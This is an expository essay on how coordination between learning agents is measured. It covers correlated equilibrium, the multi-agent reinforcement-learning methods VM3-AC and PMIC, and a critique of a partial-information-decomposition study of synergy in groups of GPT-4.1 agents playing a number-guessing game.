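Mutual information has the same value for robots that always meet as for robots that never do, and the same value for a perfect convention as for separate coin tosses. As with the lamp team, the 1 bit also drops to zero for an observer who can see the coin. *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* makes a similar point about two people whose matching choices look coordinated.

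The convention does as well as the shared coin, and the same is true for any team with a common reward and a signal that carries no information about the environment. The team's expected return is an average over the values of the signal, and an average can't exceed its largest member, so the agents lose nothing by always acting as they would under the best value. A shared signal can therefore raise the return of a trained team only in special circumstances, such as a game against an opponent who would exploit predictable behavior. It may still help during training, before the team has learned which joint action is best.

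### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists have studied shared randomness since 1974, when Robert Aumann introduced the idea that became known as *correlated equilibrium*. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes it as a chance device that suggests an action to each player. The suggestions form an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from them while the others obey. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the device suggests the joint action $a$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, this means that

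$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big]\ge 0$$

for every suggested action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. The shared coin in the meeting game passes this test, since a robot that ignored it would miss its partner.

When players' interests differ, a shared coin can treat them equally. In one of Aumann's examples, two players want to choose the same option, but one option gives the first player 2 and the second 1, and the other does the reverse. A convention would always favour the same player, while a coin flip gives each 1.5 on average. Randomising independently in equilibrium gives each only two-thirds.

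Players can do better with less dependence between their actions. In the game of *chicken*, each player can yield or go. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one goes, it gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both go, they get nothing. If a public coin flip decides who goes, each player gets 4.5 on average, and the mutual information between their actions is 1 bit. Aumann's device instead picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, or one or the other goes) and tells each player only its own action. A player told to yield can't tell whether the other will go, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. If both obey, each gets 5 on average, although the mutual information is only 0.25 bits.

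In *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, Forges and Ray (2024) review fifty years of this work. They note that correlation can't improve on ordinary equilibrium in some games, including all two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They also report that in laboratory experiments, the vast majority of people follow a mediator's suggestions.

Learning agents can use such signals too. In *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015), each agent divides the range of a common random number into intervals and assigns an action to each interval. The learning rule leads to efficient play most of the time, under a looser condition in which players must decide whether to follow the device before they hear its suggestion. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) uses arbitrary signals, like those from a clock or calendar, and measures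 their effect as the mutual information between the signal and an agent's action.

Chen and colleagues prove that if all agents know the state, a signal with enough values lets them reproduce any joint policy a central controller could carry out. But agents may treat the signal as noise, so the paper's method, Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC), rewards mutual information between the signal and the joint action. Like MAVEN's objective, this reward can be high even when only one agent responds to the signal.

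### How VM3-AC works

VM3-AC instead rewards mutual information between each pair of actions:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}I(A_t^i;A_t^j\mid s_t)\Big)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To make the information term more than zero, the algorithm draws a latent variable $z_t$ at every time step and gives it to all the agents. For someone who knows the state but not $z$, the joint policy is now an average of products,

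$$p(a_1,a_2\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_1(a_1\mid s,z)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s,z)\big]$$

which need not be a product itself. In most of the experiments, $z$ is a list of eight or ten random numbers from a normal distribution.

As in MAVEN, a guessing network turns the mutual information into a variational lower bound. Here the network $q$ guesses one agent's action from another's:

$$I(A_i;A_j\mid s)\ge H(A_j\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a_j\mid a_i,s)\big]$$

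In the meeting game, if the agents flip separate coins, the entropy is 1 bit and the guessing term is −1, so the bound is 0. If they share a coin, the bound is $1+0=1$ bit, and if they follow a convention, it is $0+0=0$. To score well, an agent must be unpredictable to outsiders but predictable to its partner. Kim and colleagues call this *correlated exploration*, because the agents try out new behaviour together.

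With $N$ agents, the bonus for agent $i$ at each step is

$$\beta H(A_i\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j\ne i}\big[\log q(a_i\mid a_j,s)+\log q(a_j\mid a_i,s)\big]$$

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $z_t$, let every agent act on its own observation and $z_t$, and store what happened.
2. Take a batch of stored steps and draw a new $z$ for each.
3. Update the critics, whose estimates now include the bonus. Each agent has two estimates of an action's value, and the algorithm uses the lower one to guard against optimism.
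4. Update the policies to choose actions with higher estimated value and a higher bonus, and train the guessing network at the same time.

The bound needs the entropy of an agent's action for someone who doesn't know $z$, which means averaging the policy over $z$ inside a logarithm. For simplicity, Kim and colleagues average outside the logarithm in step 4. They say that this works well, but it gives the entropy for someone who does know $z$, which leaves out all the variation that the shared signal causes. In the meeting game, this reduces the bonus for following the shared coin from 1 bit to 0, the same as for separate coins or a convention.

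The problem extends beyond that game. Given $s$ and $z$, the agents' actions are independent, so $H(A_j\mid s,z)$ can't be greater than $H(A_j\mid s,A_i)$. For a pair of agents, the average bonus is therefore at most zero, which they can reach by ignoring the signal. The loss as printed gives them no incentive to make their actions dependent. If the signal helps, it more likely does so by correlating the agents' exploration while they learn.

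### Results with and without the signal

Kim and colleagues tested VM3-AC on four kinds of task with continuous actions, averaging over seven training runs. In three of them, agents catch prey, collect treasure or cover landmarks. In the fourth and hardest, two to four two-legged robots carry a package together, and the episode ends if one falls. VM3-AC got higher rewards than MADDPG, versions of MAVEN and social influence adapted to continuous actions, and a plain actor-critic method without the latent variable. Its lead was especially large in the package task and in a prey-catching task where two of the four predators had to reach a prey at the same time. It also performed better than five other methods in three StarCraft battles with sparse rewards.

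In that hunt, the predators start in the centre of the map. Early in training, VM3-AC's predators tended to explore in pairs, while predators trained with a bonus for entropy alone tended to wander separately. This fits correlated exploration.

Removing the latent variable $z$ worsened results in the package task, but VM3-AC without it still beat the method that rewards entropy alone. Dependence between the agents' actions can't explain that advantage, because without $z$ the actions are independent given what the agents observe. The guessing term can then only discourage randomness, which partly cancels the entropy bonus.

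After training, the agents need the same $z$ without sending messages. One solution is to give them identical random number generators with the same seed and start them at the same time. This was the only method in the first version of the work, *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The 2023 version adds a simpler one, which is to set $z$ to its average value, zero, at every step. The agents' actions are then independent given their observations. Kim and colleagues compared the two inputs in the hunting task:

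| Input after training | 2 predators | 3 predators | 4 predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random $z$ | 413 | 734 | 1123 |
| $z$ fixed at zero | 409 | 743 | 1147 |

The differences are about 2% at most, and the fixed input did slightly better in two of the three cases. So the finished teams didn't need any mutual information between their simultaneous actions. Kim and colleagues explain that the agents store the coordination in their networks rather than in $z$. In terms of the meeting game, they may have used the coin to find the fountain and then kept going there.

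In the VM3-AC paper's toy example, two agents start at opposite sides of a plane and have to meet while moving upwards. The random input they share is always a small positive number. One agent learns to turn it into a step to the right and the other into a step to the left. The agents still meet when the random input is replaced with its average, because they only need a constant push in the right direction.

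### Tigers, deer and cats

Rewarding correlation can trap agents in an inferior joint action, as in the rescue game mentioned earlier. In this game, which Pengyi Li and colleagues call Wildlife Rescue in *PMIC*, two agents each catch up with an animal and then share a reward:

| | Agent 2: tiger | Agent 2: deer | Agent 2: cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: tiger | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: deer | −30 | 7 | 6 |
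| Agent 1: cat | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Catching nothing while the partner has the tiger costs 30 as well.

This game is hard even without an information bonus. If the partner chooses an animal at random, the tiger averages −6.3, the deer −5.7 and the cat 3.7, so both agents tend to learn to choose the cat. The deer is the best reply to both the cat and the deer, so the agents can improve from 5 to 7. They then get stuck, because the first one to switch to the tiger turns 7 into −30. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this failure, called *relative overgeneralisation*, without reference to mutual information, and tries to overcome it by rewarding agents for reaching new combinations of observations.

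A bonus for mutual information doesn't help the agents choose which animal to rescue. If they flip a shared coin to decide whether both go to the deer or both go to the cat, their actions have 1 bit of mutual information and their average reward is 6. If they flip it to decide between the tiger and the deer, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the average reward is 9. Always rescuing the tiger gives a reward of 11 but 0 bits, so if the weight on mutual information were above 2, reward plus bonus would be higher for flipping between the tiger and the deer.

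Li and colleagues trained ten teams with each method and recorded 1,000 episodes from each team. Teams trained with VM3-AC and SIC made the inferior rescues more often than those trained with PMIC. A second experiment isolates the cause better. Li and colleagues trained one network to estimate mutual information from episodes in which both agents rescued the tiger, and another from episodes in which both rescued the cat. They then used each network's estimates to guide a new team. The team guided by the first network quickly learned to rescue the tiger, and the other team settled for the cat.

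In Li and colleagues' main comparison, VM3-AC's agents never rescued any animal, but this isn't strong evidence against the method. They traced the failure to VM3-AC's use of the lower of two value estimates, which makes agents overlook rare rewards in a game with heavy penalties. MADDPG also got worse when they added the same feature, so they removed it from VM3-AC for the test described above.

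### Learning from good and bad episodes

PMIC (progressive mutual information collaboration) sorts episodes into two stores. An episode goes into the positive store if its return beats both the recent average and the worst episode already there, which it replaces once the store is full. All other episodes go into the negative store, where new ones push out the oldest. One network estimates a lower bound on mutual information from the positive store, and another estimates an upper bound from the negative store. The reward at each step is

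$$r_t+\alpha\,I^{+}(s_t;\mathbf{a}_t)-\beta\,I^{-}(s_t;\mathbf{a}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action and $I^{+}$ and $I^{-}$ are the two networks' scores for the current step. The agents are thus drawn towards behaviour like that in their best episodes and away from what they did in the others.

This measure is the mutual information between the state and the joint action, rather than between one agent's action and another's. It needs no latent variable and no separate calculation for every pair of agents. It does not measure collaboration, although Li and colleagues present it that way. If two agents in separate rooms each press whichever of two buttons lights up at random, the state determines both actions and the measure is 2 bits, even though the agents have nothing to do with each other. In the meeting game, every team would score zero because there is only one state.

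PMIC may therefore work mainly because the agents learn from the two stores which behaviour to copy. When Li and colleagues merged the stores, performance dropped. PMIC also did better than a method that only imitates good episodes, so steering away from bad episodes probably helps too. In another test, a team had settled on an inferior rescue, and its reward gradually rose after they began penalising information from the negative store at two million steps.

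Adding PMIC to an existing algorithm gave better results than the alternatives across six tasks with simple simulated bodies, two with jointed robots and six StarCraft battles. In a hunt with 24 predators, only those trained with PMIC or VM3-AC learned to work together. PMIC also ran much faster than VM3-AC. On a robot with six agents controlling its joints, 1,000 steps took 31 seconds with PMIC, 183 with VM3-AC and 24 with plain MADDPG. But PMIC's two weights need tuning for each task, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees that it finds the best joint behaviour.

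Li and colleagues also found that when rewards were sparse, maximising mutual information alone made the original algorithm perform worse, whether they used their own measure or the others. With such sparse rewards, the bonus guides the agents more than the reward does. But VM3-AC did well on StarCraft with sparse rewards in Kim and colleagues' tests, so the effect may depend on the task or the details of training.

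The 2023 paper on VM3-AC came out a year after PMIC but doesn't cite it, and later researchers are divided between the two approaches. *Breaking the mold* (2024) still adds the plain mutual information between two agents' actions to the return. Its stated aim is to encourage beneficial dependence, but the formula rewards harmful dependence just as much. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) has a two-sided aim closer to PMIC's. Its method measures the information between messages and actions, and is meant to make agents use messages that arrive intact while limiting the harm from those that don't.

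*CoLF* (2026) avoids one of the problems by giving the agents different roles. Two robots carry an object, and only the leader knows the destination. The follower learns to predict the leader's action from its local observations. The information term contains the entropy of the leader's actions, but this is a constant in the follower's training, so the follower can raise its score only by predicting the leader better, not by making anyone behave more randomly. Whether better prediction is useful depends on where the leader is going.

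## Ten language models guessing a number: synergy in a group

Most of the measures so far compare two things at a time, such as two agents' actions. They can miss *synergy*, the information that sources give only in combination, as with the agent that goes left only when its two team-mates' coin tosses match.

*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate synergy from the other ways several sources can give information about a target. Riedl (2025) used it in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether groups of language models are more than collections of individuals.

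### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose you receive two letters. If both contain the same message, the information is *redundant*, because either letter would be enough. If one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is *synergistic*, because you need both to read the message. Information that you can learn from only one letter is *unique* to that letter. The example of the two letters comes from *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026).

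For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, these parts have to add up as follows, where $R$ is the redundancy, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the unique parts, and $S$ is the synergy:

$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

We can calculate the left-hand sides from the probabilities, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

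$$S-R=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y)$$

To go further, researchers have to define one of the parts, and most define redundancy. A common definition, *minimum mutual information*, sets $R$ equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

Suppose two agents each press a button half the time, independently, and an alarm sounds only if both press. Either agent's action alone gives 0.31 bits about the alarm, and both together give 0.81 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. Measuring redundancy by minimum mutual information gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) find 0.31 bits of synergy in the same example, using a measure of how much one could disclose about the alarm without revealing either agent's action.

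More mathematics won't settle which figure is right, because reasonable requirements on such measures conflict. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and no consensus. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can have all of these properties, although ordinary mutual information does:

- None of the parts is ever negative.
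- Renaming the outcomes of a variable changes nothing.
- Information about a target with two components equals the information about one component plus the information about the other once the first is known.

The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7,579 with five. With three or more variables, it is doubtful whether the parts can add up to the total. Take two coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these determine the third, but neither of the two helps to predict it alone, so there is 1 bit of synergy about each variable. That makes 3 bits, although the whole system has an entropy of only 2 bits. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) argues from cases like this that the framework's basic assumption, that the parts sum to the total, is incompatible with synergy. For a group of ten agents, researchers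 are therefore limited to pairs, triplets or summary scores.

### The game and the prompts

In Riedl's game, ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each pick a whole number from 0 to 50. The numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing.

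On a web page about the study, Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all switch to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that all respond in the same way can alternate between these totals indefinitely. To reach 55, they have to guess different numbers, for example with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6. Human groups can reliably solve such games by taking on different roles.

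In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. This makes sense if identical agents can come to act differently only by chance.

The main experiment used three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

- *Plain* explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
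- *Persona* also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- *Theory of mind* kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess.

The theory-of-mind prompt told agents to consider which roles the others might be playing, such as guessing higher or lower, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. It therefore suggested the division of labour that the study was meant to detect. No group received these instructions without personas, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of combining them with personas.

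### Three tests for synergy

Let $X_{k,t}$ be agent $k$'s guess in round $t$ minus an equal share of the target, and let $V_t$ be the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target. The games are short, so Riedl reduced each variable to two values, roughly "high" and "low", before computing any information measures.

*Emergence capacity* measures the synergy within a pair of agents, with their current guesses as the sources and their next guesses as the target. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs. The main analysis used Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy, and a check used minimum mutual information. Under both definitions, redundancy depends on how much each source reveals about the target, not on whether the sources reveal the same information. The measured synergy can therefore be positive even for independent coins, as the next section explains.

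The *practical criterion* compares the group with the sum of its members:

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the ten guesses' separate contributions do when added together. If the agents all provide the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

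The *triplet test* measures how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the next group error, and how much this improves on the best pair among them:

$$I_3=I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),\qquad G_3=I_3-\max(\text{information from any two of them})$$

The group's scores are the medians over all 120 triplets.

For the ten agents that all alternate between 5 and 6, any one guess perfectly predicts the next error, so $I_3$ is 1 bit and the third agent adds nothing, which makes $G_3$ zero. Emergence capacity is also zero, and the practical criterion is $1-10=-9$ bits. A group that immediately split into fives and sixes would score zero on all these tests, because its guesses would never vary. So the tests can detect agents searching for a division of labour but, like the other statistical measures, can't detect one that is already fixed.

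### Shuffling identities and shuffling time

Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data to judge whether it was higher than chance would produce. The *identity shuffle* randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. If three agents guessed 4, 6 and 5, the shuffled record might have them guessing 5, 4 and 6. The total stays the same in every round, but any stable roles disappear.

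The main text and the appendix describe the *timing shuffle* differently. The main text's version shifts agents' series in time, which preserves each agent's own habits but breaks their alignment with one another. The appendix's version cuts the game into two-round blocks and reorders them, keeping all ten agents' guesses together. The second procedure tests something different because it disrupts each agent's own habits, so a score above its baseline may mean only that the past helps to predict the future.

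One advantage of shuffling in blocks of two is that it preserves a strict alternation between high and low, so subtracting the shuffled score removes the 1 bit of $I_3$ that an alternating group would otherwise get. But a group whose total stayed too high for several rounds and then too low for several would still score higher than its shuffled version, whether or not its members complemented one another. Riedl first removed straight-line trends from the guesses, which would remove only some of this effect.

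### Predictable groups that did no better

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The information measures did, but they disagreed about which prompt produced the most coordination:

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above shuffled data | $p=1.5\times10^{-16}$ | $p=6.6\times10^{-7}$ | $p=0.02$ |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
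| Triplet information $I_3$ above shuffled data | $p=0.97$ | $p=0.85$ | $p=3.5\times10^{-14}$ |
| Gain over the best pair, $G_3$ | Slightly positive ($p=0.026$) | About zero | About zero |

The theory-of-mind groups stand out only for $I_3$. They were the only groups in which three agents' guesses helped to predict the group's next error. But a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so these groups looked more redundant than synergistic. Riedl acknowledges this and suggests that agents who receive only group feedback do best by aligning with the group as a whole. On the web page, Riedl less carefully describes both the practical criterion and emergence capacity as significantly elevated with the theory-of-mind prompt, although the paper's evidence for both was weakest with that prompt.

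The result for emergence capacity also depends on the baseline. With guesses sorted into three bins instead of two and trends removed, synergy was significant with the Plain and Persona prompts but not with theory of mind ($p=0.99$). When the baseline was simulated agents that mechanically follow a binary search, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy ($p=0.025$). Riedl considers the second baseline stricter because it removes what agents would do without coordinating. That is a fair argument, but a conclusion that reverses with the choice of baseline needs stronger evidence than $p=0.025$.

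There is better evidence that the agents took on different roles. A separate statistical model tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates. Such differences were more common with personas and more common still with theory of mind. $G_3$ was significant more often against the timing shuffle than against the identity shuffle, which Riedl also cites as a sign that synergy depends on lasting identities. But this means that mixing up the agents lowered the score less than mixing up the rounds, which seems to suggest that synergy depends more on timing than on identity.

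It didn't matter which personas a group received, or how diverse they were. The personas may have worked simply by making otherwise identical agents different from each other.

To test whether synergy helped groups succeed, Riedl measured it over only the first ten rounds. Groups that fail play for longer and so have more time to develop complicated patterns, which means that scores from whole games could make synergy look harmful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did ($\beta=0.24$, $p=0.014$). Each one-unit increase in redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by $e^{0.24}\approx1.27$. This fits the idea that a group needs both a shared aim and different contributions, but it is a correlation, because the experiment did not directly control the amount of synergy. A further analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success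 by raising synergy, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance ($p=0.053$).

### What 600 pooled tests can support

For the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of single groups had a $p$-value below 0.05, when chance alone would give 5%. That is 21 groups out of 600, against an expected 30. Yet when Riedl pooled all the $p$-values by *Fisher's method*, the result was below $10^{-16}$. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the $p$-values:

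$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{600}\ln p_i$$

If no group shows an effect, $F$ should be about 1,200. A large value can come from a few very small $p$-values or from many that are slightly low. For instance, if all 600 groups had $p=0.25$, no single group would be remarkable, but the pooled $p$-value would be about $10^{-17}$.

Something like this probably happened here. With 200 shuffles per group, the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.005 (unless a group's $p$-value is recorded as exactly zero, which alone would make the pooled test significant). Even if all 21 significant groups had $p=0.005$ and the others were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, $F$ would still be about 1,200. So the evidence must come from a slight shift in $p$-values across hundreds of groups.

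A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, supports this reading. About 3.3% of its groups were individually significant, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but its pooled $p$-value was 1. Its groups mostly scored lower than their shuffled versions, perhaps because the agents changed their guesses together and the formula subtracted their shared information many times.

The pooled test can therefore support the claim that GPT-4.1 groups, taken together, differ from shuffled data. It can't show which groups have synergy, how many do, or whether the effect is large enough to matter. It also can't distinguish a slight synergy in every group from a slight mismatch between the real and shuffled games, because both add up across groups in the same way.

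The game could produce such a mismatch. The group's error determines the feedback, which every agent uses to choose its next guess. The error can therefore predict the next error well even if no single guess does. In that case, the practical criterion will be positive although each agent is only following the feedback. Riedl and Rosas warn in their guidelines that if the individual terms are close to zero, a positive score reflects the group variable and not synergy. However, the median score stayed above zero (0.11 bits) after Riedl subtracted the behaviour of the simulated binary searchers.

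But the correction for chance is not always reliable. The error has only two values, so the practical criterion can't exceed 1 bit, yet the corrected scores go up to 4.88 bits. Since the correction subtracts the score of the shuffled data, that score must have been below −3.8 bits in at least one group.

The feedback also makes it hard to say what counts as a response to another agent, because an agent's guess affects the others only if it moves the total from too low to too high or the reverse. A direct test would be to replace one agent's guess, keep the other nine the same, and check whether the feedback and the next guesses changed. This would reveal influence, but an agent can be influenced by the total without knowing that others are taking on roles.

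### Weaker models and endless reasoning

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, Plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, Persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Practical criterion, pooled $p$ | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.66 | 0.0002 |

Personas raised the success rate in all four models, but adding the theory-of-mind instructions lowered it in three of them. Emergence capacity was significant in all four when pooled, even in the Llama 8B groups, which mostly failed. The practical criterion was less consistent. Gemini's groups succeeded most often but did not pass the pooled test, although other tests of the same score were significant with two of the three prompts. Agents behaved detectably differently from each other in between 80%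 and 92% of the Llama 8B groups, so differences between agents are not enough to solve the game.

Qwen3's agents reasoned at length before answering, and some had the unusual problem of getting stuck. In a typical case, an agent reasoned that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, but guesses had to be whole numbers, so it should reread the instructions. This reasoning left out the fact that the others' guesses were changing too. Other agents took this into account but couldn't settle on how to allow for it. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and reduced it by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. The instruction may also have helped the group coordinate, since the total is easier for the others to correct when an agent repeats its guess.

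### Human players who stand still

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the synergy analysis. The closest study, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), compared language models with human players in the same game but did not use information decomposition. Groups of 2 to 17 players played at most 15 rounds per game. In half of the games, players also learned how far off the total was.

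In groups of 10 or more, 19% of the human players kept the same guess for an entire game when they knew the size of the error, which left fewer people to coordinate. No language model agent did this. The models also overreacted, changing their total by about 1.4 times the error on average, while people corrected only about three-quarters of it. Knowing the size of the error helped people a good deal but helped the models very little. When players were told only "too high" or "too low", as in Riedl's game, some models needed fewer rounds than people, especially in small and medium groups.

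Maini and colleagues also tried telling agents to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group. In groups of two or three, this made no systematic difference. Mixing different models made behaviour more varied but didn't improve results. Training did improve them. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for keeping its guess, with sensible reasons, groups did best at intermediate stages of training, when agents sometimes kept their guesses and sometimes changed them. An agent can learn this habit without any model of its team-mates.

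Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested theory-of-mind prompting directly in *Theory of Scene*. Their agents were copies of one model that chose targets at the same time without communicating. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if all the agents did. Predicting the others' choices helped agents split up, even though the predictions were right only about 30% of the time, because even a wrong prediction can send an agent to a different target. It didn't help them converge. When several targets were equally attractive, each agent guessed separately which one the others would prefer, and their guesses often differed.

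The guessing game requires agents to split up, so these results are compatible with the theory-of-mind prompt helping there. They also suggest that the prompt may help more by making agents different than by making them understand one another. Yuan and colleagues got better results by telling agents to work out a division of labour from the shared scene and their own role label, without predicting anyone's intentions. This instruction, which in effect has the agents derive the same convention separately, raised success on their benchmark from 71.1% to 99.6%.

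Some of Riedl's agents wrote about their team-mates, for example that others might round up, so rounding down would be safer. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of language models working together in simulated physical tasks, cautions against treating either frequent mentions of a partner or better coordination as evidence that a model attributes mental states to others. Riedl also says that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition.

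### Should claims of emergence rest on this decomposition?

People who build teams of language models often say that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) lists measuring emergent behaviour as one of four areas where such work departs from multi-agent systems theory. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed calling a system's behaviour *emergent* only if the system has synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They argue that without a shared definition, nobody can compare claims of emergence or show that one is wrong.

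Riedl and Rosas apply the definition to groups of agents, to the components inside a language model, and to people working with AI. The case of people working with AI shows how to avoid choosing a redundancy measure. If a measure allows no negative parts, redundancy can't exceed the information in either source. When one source is uninformative by itself, redundancy must therefore be zero, and all such measures agree on the synergy. For this reason, Riedl and Rosas focus on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone and that people found hard. They argue that the remaining improvement from working together on these questions must be almost entirely synergy. The agent that checks whether two coins match is an equally clear case, but the guessing game isn't, because one agent's guess can be informative about the next error.

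Riedl and Rosas reply to four objections, one of which is that simpler measures, such as mutual information, are good enough. They agree that these measures are useful, but point out that mutual information lumps redundancy and synergy together. They see the decomposition as a way to interpret simpler tests and don't insist that everyone compute it.

Another objection is that *O-information*, a single score for the balance between redundancy and synergy, would work as well and is much easier to compute for large groups. But *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) notes that a shift in this score towards synergy can mean more synergy, less redundancy, or both. Riedl and Rosas accept O-information as an estimate, but argue that we still need to distinguish redundancy from synergy to say what it estimates.

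A third objection is that researchers already have tools for interactions among many parts, such as networks whose links can join more than two members. Riedl and Rosas answer that these describe which parts interact but not whether the resulting information is redundant or synergistic. Finally, critics might say that language model components, teams of agents and human–AI pairs are too different to share a theory. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is an empirical question, and they offer predictions to test it.

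The replies to the first two objections make the proposal easier to accept but also weaker. The decomposition is useful as a vocabulary because it distinguishes agents that duplicate one another from agents that complement one another, and "coordination" can mean either. But it gives a definite answer as a test only after researchers choose the parts, the target, the time lag and usually the redundancy measure. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine these choices, and they ask researchers to report them and try alternatives.

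The guessing-game study follows some of these guidelines better than others. It uses several baselines and two redundancy measures, but Liardi and colleagues note that minimum mutual information inherited the main flaw of Williams and Beer's measure, so agreement between the two is weak support for the results. Under the guidelines, the second measure should come from a different family. Emergence capacity, the test that single groups passed most often, measures synergy about the agents' own next guesses. That synergy may have nothing to do with reaching the hidden number, in which case it wouldn't count as emergence under the 2026 definition.

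## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The experiments described so far used different games, so their scores are hard to compare. We can work out every measure exactly for much simpler teams. In each of the following six teams, two agents choose heads or tails at every step.

1. **Coin team:** each agent tosses its own fair coin and plays the result.
2. **Signal team:** both agents see the same fair coin toss at every step and play what it shows.
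3. **Copying team:** agent 1 tosses a fair coin, and agent 2 copies the result one step later, with one error in ten.
4. **Hidden-bit team:** before each episode, both agents receive the same random bit, which an observer can't see. They play it at every step until the episode ends.
5. **Convention team:** both agents always play heads.
6. **Scored coin team:** the agents toss separate coins, as in the coin team, and earn a point whenever the results differ.

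In the table, lagged information is the mutual information between agent 1's action and agent 2's next action. The conditional column gives the larger of the same-step and lagged mutual information, given the signal or the hidden bit. The intervention column gives the change in agent 2's chance of playing heads when an experimenter switches agent 1's action from tails to heads.

| Team | Same-step information | Lagged information | Conditional information | Effect of intervention | Synergy about the score |
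|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | No score |
| Signal | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | None | No score |
| Copying | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 80 percentage points, one step later | No score |
| Hidden-bit | 1 bit across episodes, 0 within one | 1 bit across episodes, 0 within one | 0 | None | No score |
| Convention | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | No score |
| Scored coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 1 bit |

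The coin team and the convention team have identical rows, although one team's actions match half the time and the other's always match.

### The same coin, tossed more or less often

In the signal, hidden-bit and convention teams, the two agents match perfectly, and neither responds to the other. The teams' scores differ because what the agents agree on changes more often in some teams than in others.

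The signal team gets a new coin toss at every step, so even a short record contains many tosses. The hidden bit changes only between episodes. Within an episode both agents' actions are constant, so they have no entropy and no mutual information. If we pool many episodes, about half are all heads and half all tails. One agent's action then determines the other's, and their mutual information is 1 bit.

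The convention team is like a team that flipped its coin only once, during training. If heads and tails earn the same reward, chance may decide which one the agents settle on, and a second training run might produce a team that always plays tails. Someone could then find the missing bit by pooling records from many training runs, but not from a record of one trained team, however long it is.

Two of the training methods fit this pattern. MAVEN gives its agents one code per episode, as in the hidden-bit team. VM3-AC gives its agents a new random input at every step, as in the signal team. When Kim and colleagues fixed that input at zero after training, the team became close to a convention team, and the reward barely changed.

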